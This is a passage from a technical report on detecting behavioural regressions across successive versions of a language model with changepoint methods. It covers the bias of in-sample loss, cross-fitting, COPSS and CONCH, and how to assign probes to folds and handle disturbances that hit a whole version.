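| Held-out loss (misfit alone) | 0 | 40 |

Compared with the true split, the wrong split has an in-sample loss 10 units lower but a held-out loss 40 units higher. These numbers are invented but consistent with each other. About 25 of the 40 units would come from errors in 25 extra coefficients, and the other 15 from using one set of coefficients for two kinds of behaviour.

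More data might help. With twice as many probes, the 15 units would become 30, while the 25 units from the extra coefficients would stay the same. The misfit would then be 55 and the extra optimism 50, so the true split would have the lower in-sample loss, but only by 5 units. An analyst can't count on this, because a cross-validated lasso often selects more variables when it has more data.

A cross-validated lasso uses held-out data only to choose λ. The analyst then refits the lasso to the whole segment with that λ and measures the loss on the same results, so the changepoint search still relies on an in-sample loss.

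### Adding the optimism back

Since optimism has a formula, an analyst could estimate it and add it to the in-sample loss. In the tally, adding 20 to −20 and 70 to −30 would give 0 and 40, which puts the splits in the right order. For a lasso with a fixed λ, the analyst would only need to count the nonzero coefficients in each segment and add two noise units for each.

The count of selected variables is reliable only because the lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Choosing variables by looking at the results normally uses up extra degrees of freedom, but *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) explains that the "deficit" from shrinkage makes up for the "surplus" from selection. Best-subset selection tries every combination of variables and does no shrinking, so nothing offsets its surplus. In an example from *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, it used about 9 degrees of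 freedom to select just under 3 variables, so a correction based on the count would be about a third of what it should be.

Using the results to choose a tuning value adds to the optimism. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) points out that the degrees of freedom must account for that choice too, and *Excess Optimism* (2016) studies this additional bias. To calculate the optimism, the analyst also needs the noise variance, which for pass-or-fail results changes with the failure rate. A neural network or a large set of decision trees usually has no simple count of degrees of freedom. Measuring the error on held-out results avoids the calculation.

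### The cross term

Qian and colleagues explain the bias by dividing the error in a segment's loss into a concentration term, a cross term and a squared term, in their Proposition 1. For linear regression all three come from expanding a square. Let b be the best coefficients for the segment, meaning those that an analyst would find with unlimited data from the same mix of versions. Let eᵢ be the error that remains when predicting result i with b, and let dᵢ be the difference between the fitted model's prediction and the prediction from b. Then

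in-sample loss = Σeᵢ² − 2Σeᵢdᵢ + Σdᵢ².

The concentration term is the chance variation of Σeᵢ² around its expected value. It does not involve the fitted coefficients, so changing how the model is fitted or scored cannot remove it, but in a long segment it is small relative to the total. The squared term, Σdᵢ², can only raise the loss, and it is small if the fitted model is close to the best one.

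The cross term, −2Σeᵢdᵢ, causes the bias. When the analyst fits and scores on the same results, the fitted model has moved towards those results, so dᵢ tends to have the same sign as eᵢ and the products add up. On held-out results, the errors are independent of the fitted coefficients, so the products cancel on average.

For example, in ordinary least squares with 35 coefficients in total and constant noise, the squared term averages 35 noise units. The in-sample cross term averages −70, so the loss is on average 35 units too low. On new answers to the same prompts, the cross term averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the loss is on average 35 units too high. The 70-unit gap between the two losses is the optimism in the tally.

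The cross term has the same average for every cut when the set of variables is fixed, but with a cross-validated lasso it varies with λ and the number of variables selected, and it can be largest in the segments that mix old and new behaviour. This agrees with Qian and colleagues' more general observation that flexible methods often give inaccurate changepoints, particularly if they involve tuning or model selection.

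### Ridgeless regression

In-sample loss can also fail by giving no information about the changepoint's location. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, and ridgeless regression is its limit as λ shrinks to zero. If there are more variables than results, many sets of coefficients usually fit the results perfectly, with zero in-sample loss, and ridgeless regression selects the set with the smallest sum of squares. Such a model can still predict new results fairly well.

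Its in-sample loss is zero for every segmentation, as Qian and colleagues note. A changepoint search then minimises only the penalty, so it reports no changepoints whenever the penalty is positive. If the analyst requires exactly one changepoint, all positions tie, and the answer depends on rounding errors or on how the program breaks ties. The cross-validated lasso at least gives a loss with a minimum, though that minimum may be in the wrong place.

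Adding the optimism back does not break the tie. A model that reproduces all its results has as many degrees of freedom as there are results, so the correction is 2nσ² for every segmentation of n results. New answers to the same prompts would not break the tie either, since the model predicts for each prompt the answer it was fitted to. Only prompts that were not used in fitting can show that a model fitted to a mixture of versions predicts worse. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) therefore extends degrees of freedom beyond fixed inputs, starting from an estimate of prediction error instead of using degrees of freedom to obtain one.

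### Segment models for probe results

Reusing data is safe with a single pass rate. It is also safe with separate pass rates for a few groups of probes, such as medical and legal prompts, if the analyst chose the groups before looking at the results. But if the analyst forms the groups by looking for probes that got worse together, the number and make-up of the groups can differ from segment to segment, and so can the optimism.

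Reusing data is usually unsafe with a classifier that predicts failure from a prompt's embedding, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a language model produces to represent a text. Such a classifier needs a limit on its complexity, such as a lasso penalty or an early-stopping rule, and analysts normally tune this limit on the same data. A large difference in the number of selected variables between the best few candidate splits is a warning sign. In the tally, that number rises from 10 to 35, which adds 50 units of optimism, far more than the wrong split's lead of 10 units.

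A behaviour profile records many scores for each version, such as its result on each probe. A natural segment model has a separate failure rate for each of the 400 probes. Ridgeless regression on the probes' embeddings usually gives the same estimates when the analyst runs the same probes on every version, because repeated runs of a probe have identical embeddings and the regression's best fit to them is their average result.

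With constant noise, this model would be harmless on average, since it has 400 rates in every segment. It is harmful with pass-or-fail results because their noise depends on the failure rate. Suppose that every probe in the invented example has the same failure rate, 5% before the change and 9% after it. The expected in-sample loss, in units of squared error, is 245.0 for the correct cut after version 7 and 241.7 for a cut after version 11, the lowest of all 11 cuts. The later cut leaves version 12 in a segment of its own, where 400 rates fit 400 results exactly. This removes the most loss because results are noisier after the change. With a single rate, unequal noise favours the cut after version 11 over the correct one by only 0.2 noise units. With 400 rates, this advantage grows to 81 noise units, while treating versions 8 to 11 like the earlier ones adds only 26 to the loss.

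Choosing the cut by held-out loss would also misplace the changepoint in this model, because errors in the estimated rates add to the loss on new results, and add most where the results are noisy. The expected loss on new answers to the same probes is therefore lowest for a cut after version 1. The analyst has too few results to estimate each rate, since no probe has more than 12. If every probe were run five times on every version, and the number of changepoints were fixed at one, both the in-sample loss and the loss on new answers would on average be lowest for the correct cut.

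## How many changes there are, and how sure the date is

An analyst who does not know how many changes there were has to choose a number and then decide how far to trust each estimated date. To cross-fit a segment's loss, the analyst divides the results into parts called folds, predicts each fold with a model fitted to the others, and adds up the prediction errors. This removes the optimistic bias in the loss, but choosing the number of changes and judging the dates both use the same results again.

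### Why held-out loss still needs a penalty

Choosing the number of changes with the lowest held-out loss, without a penalty for extra changes, is too lenient, even though held-out loss, unlike in-sample loss, can rise when the analyst adds a changepoint.

Suppose behaviour never changed, the segment model is a single rate, and the analyst tests one boundary picked in advance. The analyst splits the results into V folds and predicts each fold from the others. Let e be the difference between the two sides of the boundary, in standard errors. In units of the noise variance, adding the boundary lowers the held-out loss by e² minus a penalty for errors in the fitted rates, which averages (2V − 1)/(V − 1). With five folds the average penalty is 2.25, and for Gaussian noise e² exceeds the penalty 21% of the time, so the analyst accepts a false boundary. With two folds the average penalty is higher,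 at 3, but it varies so much that the analyst accepts the false boundary a third of the time. Searching over 11 boundaries makes finding a false one more likely.

Qian and colleagues therefore keep the penalty γ in their objective after cross-fitting the losses. They have no theory for choosing the penalty and the locations jointly. In a variant of cross-fitting called recycled cross-validation, the same held-out losses also pick the segment model's tuning parameter, so one more choice depends on the same data. A practical check is to repeat the search over a range of penalties and see where the answer changes. In the invented example, any penalty from about 8 to 20 noise units would usually give the same single changepoint.

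### A held-out result beside a large jump

Pein and Shah found a different problem with choosing the number of changes by cross-validation. They study sequences with one result at each time point. Their two-fold procedure, COPSS, splits these into odd-numbered and even-numbered results. For each candidate number of changes, COPSS finds the best changepoints among the odd-numbered results and uses the segment means to predict the even-numbered ones. It then swaps the two halves, repeats the process, and adds up the squared errors from both rounds. It chooses the number of changes with the smallest total.

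This goes wrong even in a small example without noise. In a series of 42 results, the value is 1 up to result 16, 0 from result 17 to 21, and 10 from result 22 onwards. The two changes, a jump of 1 and a jump of 10, are five results apart. Among the odd-numbered results, the large jump falls between 21 and 23, so from that half alone, result 22 could be on either side of it. COPSS pairs result 22 with result 21 and predicts 0, but the true value is 10. When the halves swap, it predicts 10 for result 21, whose true value is 0.

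| | Two changes | One change |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at result 22 | 100 | 86.0 |
| Squared error at result 21 | 100 | 100 |
| Squared error at all other results | 0 | 3.3 |
| Total squared error | 200 | 189.2 |
| Total absolute error | 20 | 26.1 |

With only one change, the first segment of odd-numbered results mixes eight ones with three zeros and has a mean of 0.73. This mean describes the segment less well but is closer to 10, and squaring the errors turns that small advantage into 14 units. COPSS therefore reports one change. It tends to miss the small change when twice the large jump exceeds the small jump multiplied by the gap between the two changes, and here the two values are 20 and 5. Pein and Shah prove that with noise, if both changes are detectable and the large jump is big enough in this sense, the chance of finding the right number of changes goes to zero as the sequence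 grows.

The first result after a jump can also make COPSS find too many changes. Suppose the data contain a single jump of 100 noise standard deviations, and COPSS predicts the first result after it from the mean before it. The squared error is about 10,000 times the noise variance. If a spurious changepoint shortly before the jump raises that mean by 0.2 standard deviations, the squared error falls by about 40 times the noise variance, far more than an extra segment normally adds. In Pein and Shah's simulations with very large jumps, COPSS found too many changes about two thirds of the time. When they moved the true changepoint by one position, so that it fell between two of COPSS's pairs, the rate dropped below 9%.

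One of their remedies is to add up absolute errors instead of squared ones. The error at result 22 is then 10 with two changes and 9.3 with one. That difference is too small to outweigh the errors at the other results, so the total is lower with two changes. The other remedy keeps squared error but leaves out the held-out results next to each estimated changepoint, then rescales the remaining errors to compensate. In the example, the total is then 0 with two changes and about 3.5 with one. They prove that the chance of finding the right number of changes with this modified criterion goes to one under fairly mild conditions. They have no such theorem for absolute error, but recommend a five-fold version of it as the default because it did well in simulations.

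In one simulation with 2,048 results and 11 changes, COPSS found the right number of changes in 34% of runs. Moving one large change by a single position raised this to 75%. Five-fold cross-validation with absolute error was right in 81% of runs in both cases, and the pruned search of Killick and colleagues, with a standard penalty, was right in 96%. But that penalty depends on knowing the noise, and when the noise differed from segment to segment, the pruned search was right in 4% of runs and nearly always found too many changes. Five-fold cross-validation with absolute error was still right in 80%.

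Absolute error has a drawback for individual pass-or-fail results. If the true failure rate is p and the fitted rate is q, the expected absolute error is p + q − 2pq. This is linear in q, so chance errors in the fitted rate don't increase it on average. With two folds, adding a boundary where nothing changed would therefore lower the total error about half the time.

### Folds that contain every version

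Neither remedy is necessary when there are many results per version, because the analyst can put some of each version's results in every fold. Each fold's training data then include versions 7 and 8, so a cut between them splits the held-out results at the same place, and no held-out result falls in a gap in the training data. If each of the 42 time points above were a version with two results, one in each fold, the total squared error would be 0 for two changes and 7.6 for one.

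Putting whole versions in different folds brings the problem back. In the invented example, the change comes after version 7. An analyst who fits on the odd-numbered versions would predict a failure rate of 5% for version 8 instead of 9%, and one who fits on the even-numbered versions would predict 9% for version 7 instead of 5%. Each mistake adds 10.4 noise units to the loss of the correct segmentation. Leaving aside chance errors in the fitted rates, the correct segmentation beats "no change" by 30.2 noise units when each version's data is split across the folds, and by 12.1 when alternate versions go in different folds.

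How to form folds inside versions, and in particular whether all the results of one probe should stay together, depends on the segment model.

### Testing a date that the search chose

After finding a changepoint, an analyst may want to test whether the failure rates before and after it really differ. An ordinary test on the same results overstates the evidence, because the search chose the date at which the rates differ most.

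Suppose nothing changed over the 12 versions. At one boundary picked in advance, the gain would still exceed 3.84 noise units, the usual significance threshold, 5% of the time by chance. But the search reports the largest of 11 gains. If the gains were independent, at least one would pass the threshold with probability 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. They are strongly correlated, because a cut after version 6 and a cut after version 7 compare nearly the same results, so the true figure is lower, about 27% with Gaussian noise. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold for the largest gain would have to be about 7.3.

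With cross-fitting, the held-out loss at each boundary may be an unbiased estimate, but the smallest of the 11 losses is still too low on average. A permutation test can correct for the search if the analyst repeats the whole search on every shuffled sequence and compares the largest gain from each with the largest gain in the original sequence.

The expected gain of 30.2 in the invented example is far above either threshold, so there would be little doubt that something changed, but this kind of test does not measure how certain the date of the change is.

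### A confidence set for the date

A 95% confidence set for the changepoint is a list of candidate dates that contains the true one at least 95% of the time. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) describes CONCH, a method that builds such a list without assuming a particular distribution for the results. It does assume that there is exactly one changepoint, that results before it are independent of those after it, and that results on the same side are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

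CONCH tests each candidate date t in turn:

1. A score measures how plausible t is as the changepoint, given the results in their real order.
2. The method shuffles the results up to t among themselves, and the results after t among themselves, and computes the score again. It repeats this many times.
3. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a score no higher than the real one. The candidate stays in the set if its p-value is above 0.05.

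If t is the true date, these shuffles make no systematic difference to the score, so the real score should be typical of the shuffled ones. If t is too late, the results just before it come from the new behaviour. Shuffling mixes them with the older results and hides the evidence against t, so the real score will be unusually low.

The 95% guarantee holds for any sample size and any score, but a bad score gives a useless set. For example, the difference between the means before and after a candidate date does not change when results are reordered within each side, so every p-value would be 1 and the set would include every date. Hore and Ramdas prove that the best score compares the likelihood of a change at the candidate date t with the likelihood of a change at the true date. The true date is unknown, so they use the most likely one instead. A classifier trained to distinguish old results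 from new ones can supply the likelihoods.

The sets were narrow in their examples when the change was large:

| Sequence | True changepoint | 95% confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Gaussian values, mean rising by two standard deviations | 400 | 397, 398 and 400 |
| 800 images, photographs then sketches | 350 | 350 to 351 |
| 1,000 film reviews, positive then negative | 400 | 400 to 401 |
| 1,000 film reviews, 60% positive then 40% positive | 400 | 326 to 463 |

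Each result comes from a single run, and the image and review classifiers were trained on separate labelled data. The last row is closest to a behavioural regression, but its 20-point shift is much larger than the 4-point shift in the invented example.

An analyst without separate data can learn the score from half of the sequence, usually every other item, and run the shuffles on the other half. The cross-fitted version then repeats this with the halves swapped. Each round produces a 97.5% confidence set of dates, and the analyst keeps only the dates in both sets. Each set misses the true date at most 2.5% of the time, so the overlap misses it at most 5%.

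The choice of item matters a great deal when the sequence of versions is short. Every version is tested on the same 400 probes, which differ in difficulty, so the safest choice is to treat all of a version's results as one item and shuffle whole versions. But in the invented example, the set of dates then can't shrink to the right answer alone, however many probes the analyst runs. The candidate after version 8 is one version too late, so its left side holds seven old versions and one new one, and one shuffle in eight leaves the new version in last place. With the likelihood score and known failure rates, its p-value is therefore at least 1/8. By the same reasoning, the p-value for the candidate after version 6 is at least 1/6. If the change is large enough, the candidates after versions 5 and 9 get p-values of 1/21 and 1/36 and drop out, which leaves the dates after versions 6, 7 and 8.

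The argument behind CONCH also lets the analyst shuffle each probe's results across versions separately, which gives far more arrangements and much smaller p-values for wrong dates. This requires the probes to vary independently within a version. A server fault that made many probes fail on the same day would violate that, and the confidence set could then be too narrow.

If there was no change, each candidate passes the test at least 95% of the time, so a set that covers nearly the whole sequence is a sign that the data are not enough to locate a change. Hore and Ramdas extend their method to several changes and to dependent data in an appendix, but their main guarantee covers neither case.

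### Splitting results by adding noise

Another way to test a changepoint found by a search is to make two noisy copies of the data, one for the search and one for the test. For each result X, Dharamshi, Zou and Witten (*Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization*, 2026) draw a random number W from a distribution symmetric around zero and form the copies X + W and X − W. The analyst looks for changepoints only in the first copy.

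The copies are not independent, since both contain X, so an ordinary test on the second copy would still be biased. The method corrects for this by working out what the second copy should be on average, given the first, if there was no change at the chosen date. Because X − W equals 2X − (X + W), this expected value is

E[X − W | X + W = x] = 2 × E[X | X + W = x] − x.

Assuming no change, the analyst estimates the right-hand side by cross-fitting and subtracts it from the second copy. If there was no change, the remainder should be unrelated to anything in the first copy, including which side of the estimated changepoint a result is on. If the remainder is related to the first copy, the test rejects "no change".

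The method needs independent results with finite variance. If a search chose the hypothesis, the method also needs a model of the results' distribution whose unknown parameters the analyst can estimate well. The false alarm rate approaches the chosen level only as the sample grows. Dharamshi and colleagues tested the method on sequences of 200, 500 and 1,000 values with no true change and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They used binary segmentation to select up to four candidate changepoints in each noisy copy, and the false alarm rate stayed at the intended level in every setting.

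The amount of noise determines how the information is divided between the search and the test. With very little noise, the first copy is almost the original data, so the search works well but the test has almost no power. This flexibility is most useful when there is one result per time point. With 400 probes per version, the analyst can simply locate the change with 200 probes and test it with the other 200. In the invented example, the expected gain in the second half is 15.1 noise units, or 3.9 standard errors, which is still strong evidence. As with the finer shuffles, this assumes that the two halves share no disturbance that affects a whole version.

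### Which behaviours changed

A search over many behaviours at once finds a date but does not show which behaviours changed. Comparing each behaviour before and after that date suffers from the same bias. The search picks the date at which all the behaviours together differ most, so chance differences in the unchanged ones affect which date it picks.

In *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026) measured this bias and tested two remedies. They assume independent results and groups of components that the analyst fixed in advance. Their hold-out method locates the change with part of the time points, such as the odd-numbered ones, and tests each group on the rest. If there is only one change, this controls false alarms even when the estimated date is wrong, because an unchanged group has the same distribution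 on both sides of any date. With several changes, it controls them only if the search finds the right number of changes and places each within a known margin. The test then leaves out results near the neighbouring changepoints, which could distort the comparison.

Their grid method uses all the data both to estimate the changepoints and to test for changes. It takes a margin of error for each estimated changepoint, lays a grid of possible boundaries over these margins, and runs a two-sample test for every combination of boundaries. It reports a change in a group only if every test detects one. If the margins are right, at least one combination lies wholly inside the true segments and does not depend on the estimated dates, so the test on it is valid. Because the method requires every test to detect a change, it is at least as strict as that valid test.

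The main simulation used 500 time points with five Gaussian components each. Halfway through, the mean of one group of components shifted. The shifts below are in standard deviations. Each cell gives the false alarm rate in the unchanged group, then the share of runs that detected the change in the other group. The intended false alarm rate was 5%.

| Shift | Same data twice | Hold-out | Grid | True date known |
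|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 25%, 80% | 5%, 15% | 1%, 14% | 5%, 63% |
| 0.30 | 10%, 100% | 5%, 74% | 3%, 90% | 6%, 100% |
| 0.40 | 7%, 100% | 5%, 97% | 4%, 100% | 6%, 100% |

For the smallest shift, using the same data twice detected the change more often than a test given the true date. This apparent gain in power came from a bias that also produced five times the intended number of false alarms. The bias shrinks as the shift grows, because the search then nearly always finds the right date rather than one that happens to fit the noise.

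The grid method's guarantee depends on the margin of error, and the margin from theory is too wide to be useful. Ouerfelli and colleagues replaced a constant of 148 in the formula with 0.15, which they calibrated by simulation, so the guarantee in the table is partly empirical. The grid method also reports no change when the segments are too short for the margins. When the change was a tenth of the way from one end, it detected a shift of 0.30 in only 3% of runs, compared with 22% for hold-out. A sequence of a dozen versions has little room for margins of even one version on each side, so hold-out suits it better.

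The analyst can hold out probes instead of versions, so that both parts of the data include every version. Suppose the whole rise in the invented example comes from 200 medical probes, whose failure rate goes from 5% to 13%, while 200 coding probes stay at 5%. The analyst locates the change with half the probes in each group. The other 100 medical probes supply 700 results before the change and 500 after it, and the expected difference in their failure rate is 5 standard errors. The expected difference for the coding probes is zero.

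Each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall rate at 5% with ten groups, the simplest correction is to test each at 0.5%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. A search can also find a real change that no single group shows. For example, an update might leave two groups' failure rates unchanged but make their failures more likely to occur together, which testing each group separately would miss.

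## Applying the method to a sequence of model versions

As of December 2026, no published study appears to use cross-fitted changepoint estimation on successive versions of a language model. Qian and colleagues tested their method on simulations and on real sequences such as the movements of a dancing honey bee. Applying it to probe results means combining their theory with research on correlated data, economic panels and evaluation noise. The fold design and worked figures that follow are inferences from that research, and nobody has tested them on real model versions.

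### The nearest published practice

The closest published work searches training checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Each kind has 1,000 sentence pairs, and each pair contains one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model that has learned the rule gives the ungrammatical sentence higher surprisal, meaning lower probability. For each checkpoint, they reduced the 1,000 pairs to one number, the difference in surprisal between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and then looked for the checkpoint at which this difference shifted. In 24 of the 67 kinds, the model began to give the ungrammatical sentences lower surprisal early in training and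 almost never recovered.

The two changepoint methods they used often disagreed. The first, a form of CUSUM, picks the checkpoint with the largest difference between the mean gap before it and the mean gap after it. The second, from the software library ruptures, also reacts to changes in spread. For one contrast involving causative verbs, CUSUM put the change at training step 30,000 and ruptures put it at step 8,200. For one kind of question, CUSUM put it at step 350 and ruptures at step 4,900.

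Part of the disagreement may come from the CUSUM formula, which does not adjust for the number of checkpoints on each side of the cut. A mean over a few checkpoints varies more than a mean over many, so chance produces the largest differences near the ends of the sequence. The factor m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) in the gain from a cut corrects for this. Neither method used held-out data, and the researchers could not set aside a subset of the sentence pairs because they had only one number per checkpoint.

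The choice of score matters as much as the choice of search method. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) ran three standard detectors on signals that developers can monitor during training without labelled test data. Even the best combinations of signal and detector, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) for only 9 of 26 declines. The training loss kept improving while the model got worse. For deployed models, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* proposes changepoint alarms on a stream of scores, but it includes no experiments and does not discuss cross-fitting.

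### One probe result as the observation

With only a dozen versions, it is best to treat each probe result as one observation. In the invented example, the 4,800 results are ordered by version, in arbitrary order within each version, and the search may split the sequence only at the 11 updates. An outside analyst without a changelog can take the version boundaries from a tracker. For example, Chauvin and colleagues detected three changes between August and October 2025 in one model hosted by the provider Nebius. If the analyst misses a boundary, two versions are treated as one, and the search cannot attribute a regression to the update between them.

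If the method can place cuts only at updates, it cannot make small errors. The nearest other permitted cut is 400 results from the true one, so an estimate guaranteed to be within 399 results of the true changepoint must be exactly right.

Treating each version as one observation and holding out whole versions does not work with so few versions. If a segment contains one version, holding it out leaves nothing to fit, so the search could never find a regression in the latest release. The theory from Qian and colleagues also does not cover so short a history, because it requires every segment's length to be at least a large constant times the logarithm of the number of observations. For 12 observations the logarithm is about 2.5, so even a constant of 5 would require a segment longer than the whole history.

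Economists have a theory that fits this kind of data more closely. They call repeated measurements of many units over time a panel, and here the probes are the units and the versions are the periods. The survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) reports a 2010 result by Bai that, with enough units, least squares finds a shared break date precisely even if only one period falls before or after the break. Karavias, Narayan and Westerlund (2021), in *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels and the Stock Market Reaction*, prove that the date can be estimated consistently as the number of units grows, even if the number of periods is fixed. In their simulations, the method tended to work well with as few as 10 periods. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) adds that when the units in a panel share the same coefficients, breaks can lie close together and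 dynamic programming still applies. An analyst with enough probes may therefore be able to date a regression in the newest version, provided that the probes vary independently within that version.

### Why each fold should contain whole probes

Running the same probes on every version creates a leak. Some probes are harder than others, and a flexible segment model can memorise a probe's difficulty from its result on version 5, then use this knowledge to predict its held-out result on version 6. To see what this does to the search, write the score of probe j on version v as

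yᵥⱼ = aᵥ + bⱼ + cᵥⱼ + eᵥⱼ.

The version effect aᵥ is the version's average level. The probe effect bⱼ is the probe's usual difficulty relative to other probes. The interaction cᵥⱼ is whatever is specific to this version on this probe, and eᵥⱼ is the noise from one answer to the next.

Let ρ be the variance of the probe effects divided by the variance of the noise. If a segment model can learn from k other results of the same probe, the smallest expected squared error with which it can estimate bⱼ, in noise units, is ρ/(1 + kρ). Suppose the analyst assigns single results to folds so that each probe has one result held out at a time. In a segment of m versions, k is then m − 1, and the errors for one probe add up to

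mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

This total grows more slowly as the segment gets longer, so one long segment has a smaller total than the two segments made by cutting it. The cut raises the total because it stops the model from using a probe's earlier results to predict its later ones. If the search has to make one cut, a cut near an end adds least to the total.

Suppose that ρ is 1/4 in the invented example, so that a fifth of the variance comes from differences in difficulty. The noise variance falls from 0.0618 to 0.0494, and a model that learns difficulty as well as possible has the following expected held-out losses, in the new noise units and apart from a constant:

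| | No cut | Cut after 7 (correct) | Cut after 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single results in folds: error in difficulty | 320 | 530 | 414 |
| Single results in folds: error from mixing old and new behaviour | 43 | 0 | 38 |
| Single results in folds: total | 363 | 530 | 452 |
| Whole probes in folds: error in difficulty | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Whole probes in folds: error from mixing old and new behaviour | 38 | 0 | 33 |
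| Whole probes in folds: total | 1,238 | 1,200 | 1,233 |

If the analyst assigns results to folds individually, the search finds no change, or puts the change after version 11 if one is required. Putting all of a probe's results, from every version, in the same fold fixes this. The model then has no other results for a held-out probe, so k is 0 and the error in difficulty is ρ per result. This error totals 12 × 400 × 1/4 = 1,200 for every segmentation, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The correct cut then has the lowest loss. Its advantage over no cut is 38 units, minus about 2 for estimating a second failure rate. If each segment's model has a single failure rate, the probe effects cancel exactly when the analyst uses the same folds for every segment.

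Statisticians have studied the same leak outside changepoint detection. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) considers repeated measurements of the same entities on different days, and shows that ordinary cross-validation is unbiased if the new cases are related to the training data in the same way as the held-out cases were. Folds of single results therefore correctly estimate a model's error on another answer to a known probe, but underestimate its error on new prompts. Both this paper and the earlier *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) offer a corrected estimate. A changepoint search would need that correction for each of the 78 possible segments, so changing the folds is simpler.

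Random folds are acceptable for some other uses of cross-fitting. In *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units*, Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026) prove that causal studies can usually split correlated units at random. Such studies use cross-fitting only to remove one bias term, which still averages out when the correlation is weak enough. Balkus and colleagues note that their argument does not extend to estimating out-of-sample error, which a changepoint search minimises.

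An analyst could also hold out probes and versions together. *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2019) scores each block of results with a model fitted only to results that share neither a row nor a column with that block. With probes as rows, versions as columns and two folds in each direction, this would leave only a quarter of the results for fitting. The scheme also holds out whole versions, which is not possible with a short history.

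### Changes on these probes and on new prompts

When every version answers the same probes, the probe effects cancel in any comparison between versions, leaving the change in the version effects, the average change in the interactions, and noise. Noise is the only source of uncertainty in a claim about the 400 probes. The interactions add uncertainty to a claim about new prompts of the same kind, because another 400 prompts might have included more or fewer that the update affected.

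Suppose the whole rise from 5% to 9% comes from a tenth of the prompts, whose failure rate goes from 5% to 45%. The standard error of the rise is then 0.71 percentage points for these 400 probes and 0.93 points for new prompts. Running the same probes more times brings the first error towards zero, but the second stays above 0.6 points unless the analyst adds probes.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, for many pairs of models. In paired comparisons, where both models answer the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, without pairing, two models typically have to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable, but by only 2 to 4 points if the analyst pairs the questions and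 averages over many answers. Repeating each probe a few times is therefore often worthwhile. But the variation between repeated runs of one probe set doesn't include data noise, so error bars based on it are too narrow for claims about new prompts.

Assigning whole probes to folds has a drawback when some probes get better and others get worse, because the segment model can then lower its held-out loss only by predicting from the prompt which probes will improve. Sometimes a topic label is enough. *Test Before You Deploy* found in its trials that database and authentication functions stayed stable across versions, while tasks with structured JSON output drifted more. Individual regressions are harder to predict. Sheng and Lu found that combining several signals rarely predicted them better than the best single signal.

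An analyst who cares about particular probes can instead run each one several times per version and put the repeats in different folds. The held-out loss then measures error on new answers to those probes, so it does not support claims about new prompts.

Once the search has found a date, the analyst can look for groups of prompts on which performance fell. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method designed for models used in new settings. SHIFT tests whether performance fell by more than a chosen tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. It tests separately for changes in the mix of inputs and changes in the results for given inputs. With a fixed probe set the mix cannot change, so only the second test would matter. SHIFT compares two states and does not search a sequence for the date.

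### Disturbances shared by a whole version

An overloaded server on the day the analyst tests version 8 may affect all 400 probes. That disturbance becomes part of the version effect, and dividing the probes into folds cannot separate it from the update. Suppose such disturbances shift each version's failure rate at random, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Measured against the combined noise, the expected gain from the correct cut falls from 30.2 to 18.3, and it cannot exceed 46.7 however many probes the analyst adds.

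More probes can make the results worse if the analyst ignores the disturbances. At a boundary where nothing changed, the average gain from a cut rises from 1 unit to 1.6 with 400 probes per version, and to 7.5 with 4,000. Adding probes shrinks the ordinary noise, so each disturbance looks more like a real change.

Karavias and colleagues point out that shared shocks can make the simple least-squares estimator of the break date inconsistent. They correct for this by estimating the shocks from other variables that respond to them. With probe results, the analyst has to collect such a variable separately, for example by running the same probes at the same times on an unchanged reference model from the same provider.

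Some disturbances last long enough to affect neighbouring results. For sequences with this kind of dependence, Qian and colleagues use contiguous folds with a buffer. Each held-out fold is an unbroken stretch of the segment, and the analyst removes a further v observations on either side to separate it from the training data.

For independent data, Qian and colleagues prove that with high probability the search finds the right number of changepoints and places each within a bounded distance of the truth. Their Theorem 3 gives the same kind of guarantee for dependent data. It requires the dependence to fade exponentially with distance. The fitted model must also be stable, meaning that replacing the random inputs around the held-out stretch would change its predictions very little. The buffer must grow at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of observations, and that power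 is higher if the dependence fades slowly.

Qian and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated sequences of 1,000 observations in which each value depended strongly on the two before it. This dependence made their original method, which assigns successive observations to different folds in turn, moderately less accurate. Contiguous folds recovered some of the accuracy, and every version of cross-fitting located the changes better than in-sample loss did.

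A dozen versions are too few for such buffers. Even with the power and the constant both set to 1, the buffer would be about three versions on each side, so holding out version 4 in the segment from version 1 to version 7 would remove all seven versions. Using single results as observations does not avoid the problem, because splitting the 2,000 results in versions 8 to 12 into five contiguous folds makes each fold one version.

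Separating the probes in time within a version takes very little extra work. The analyst can divide the 400 probes into five groups of 80 and run each group as a separate batch on every version, with a pause between batches. Each group then contains whole probes and occupies its own stretch of time, with the pauses serving as buffers. If a ten-minute fault hits one batch, the other four show no change, so a cut there does not improve the predictions for the affected batch.

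Runs still need to be repeated on another day to account for a disturbance that lasts all day. A developer who has kept the old versions can do better by running them all in random order within a short period, so that changes in serving conditions no longer line up with the order of the versions.

### Graders that change

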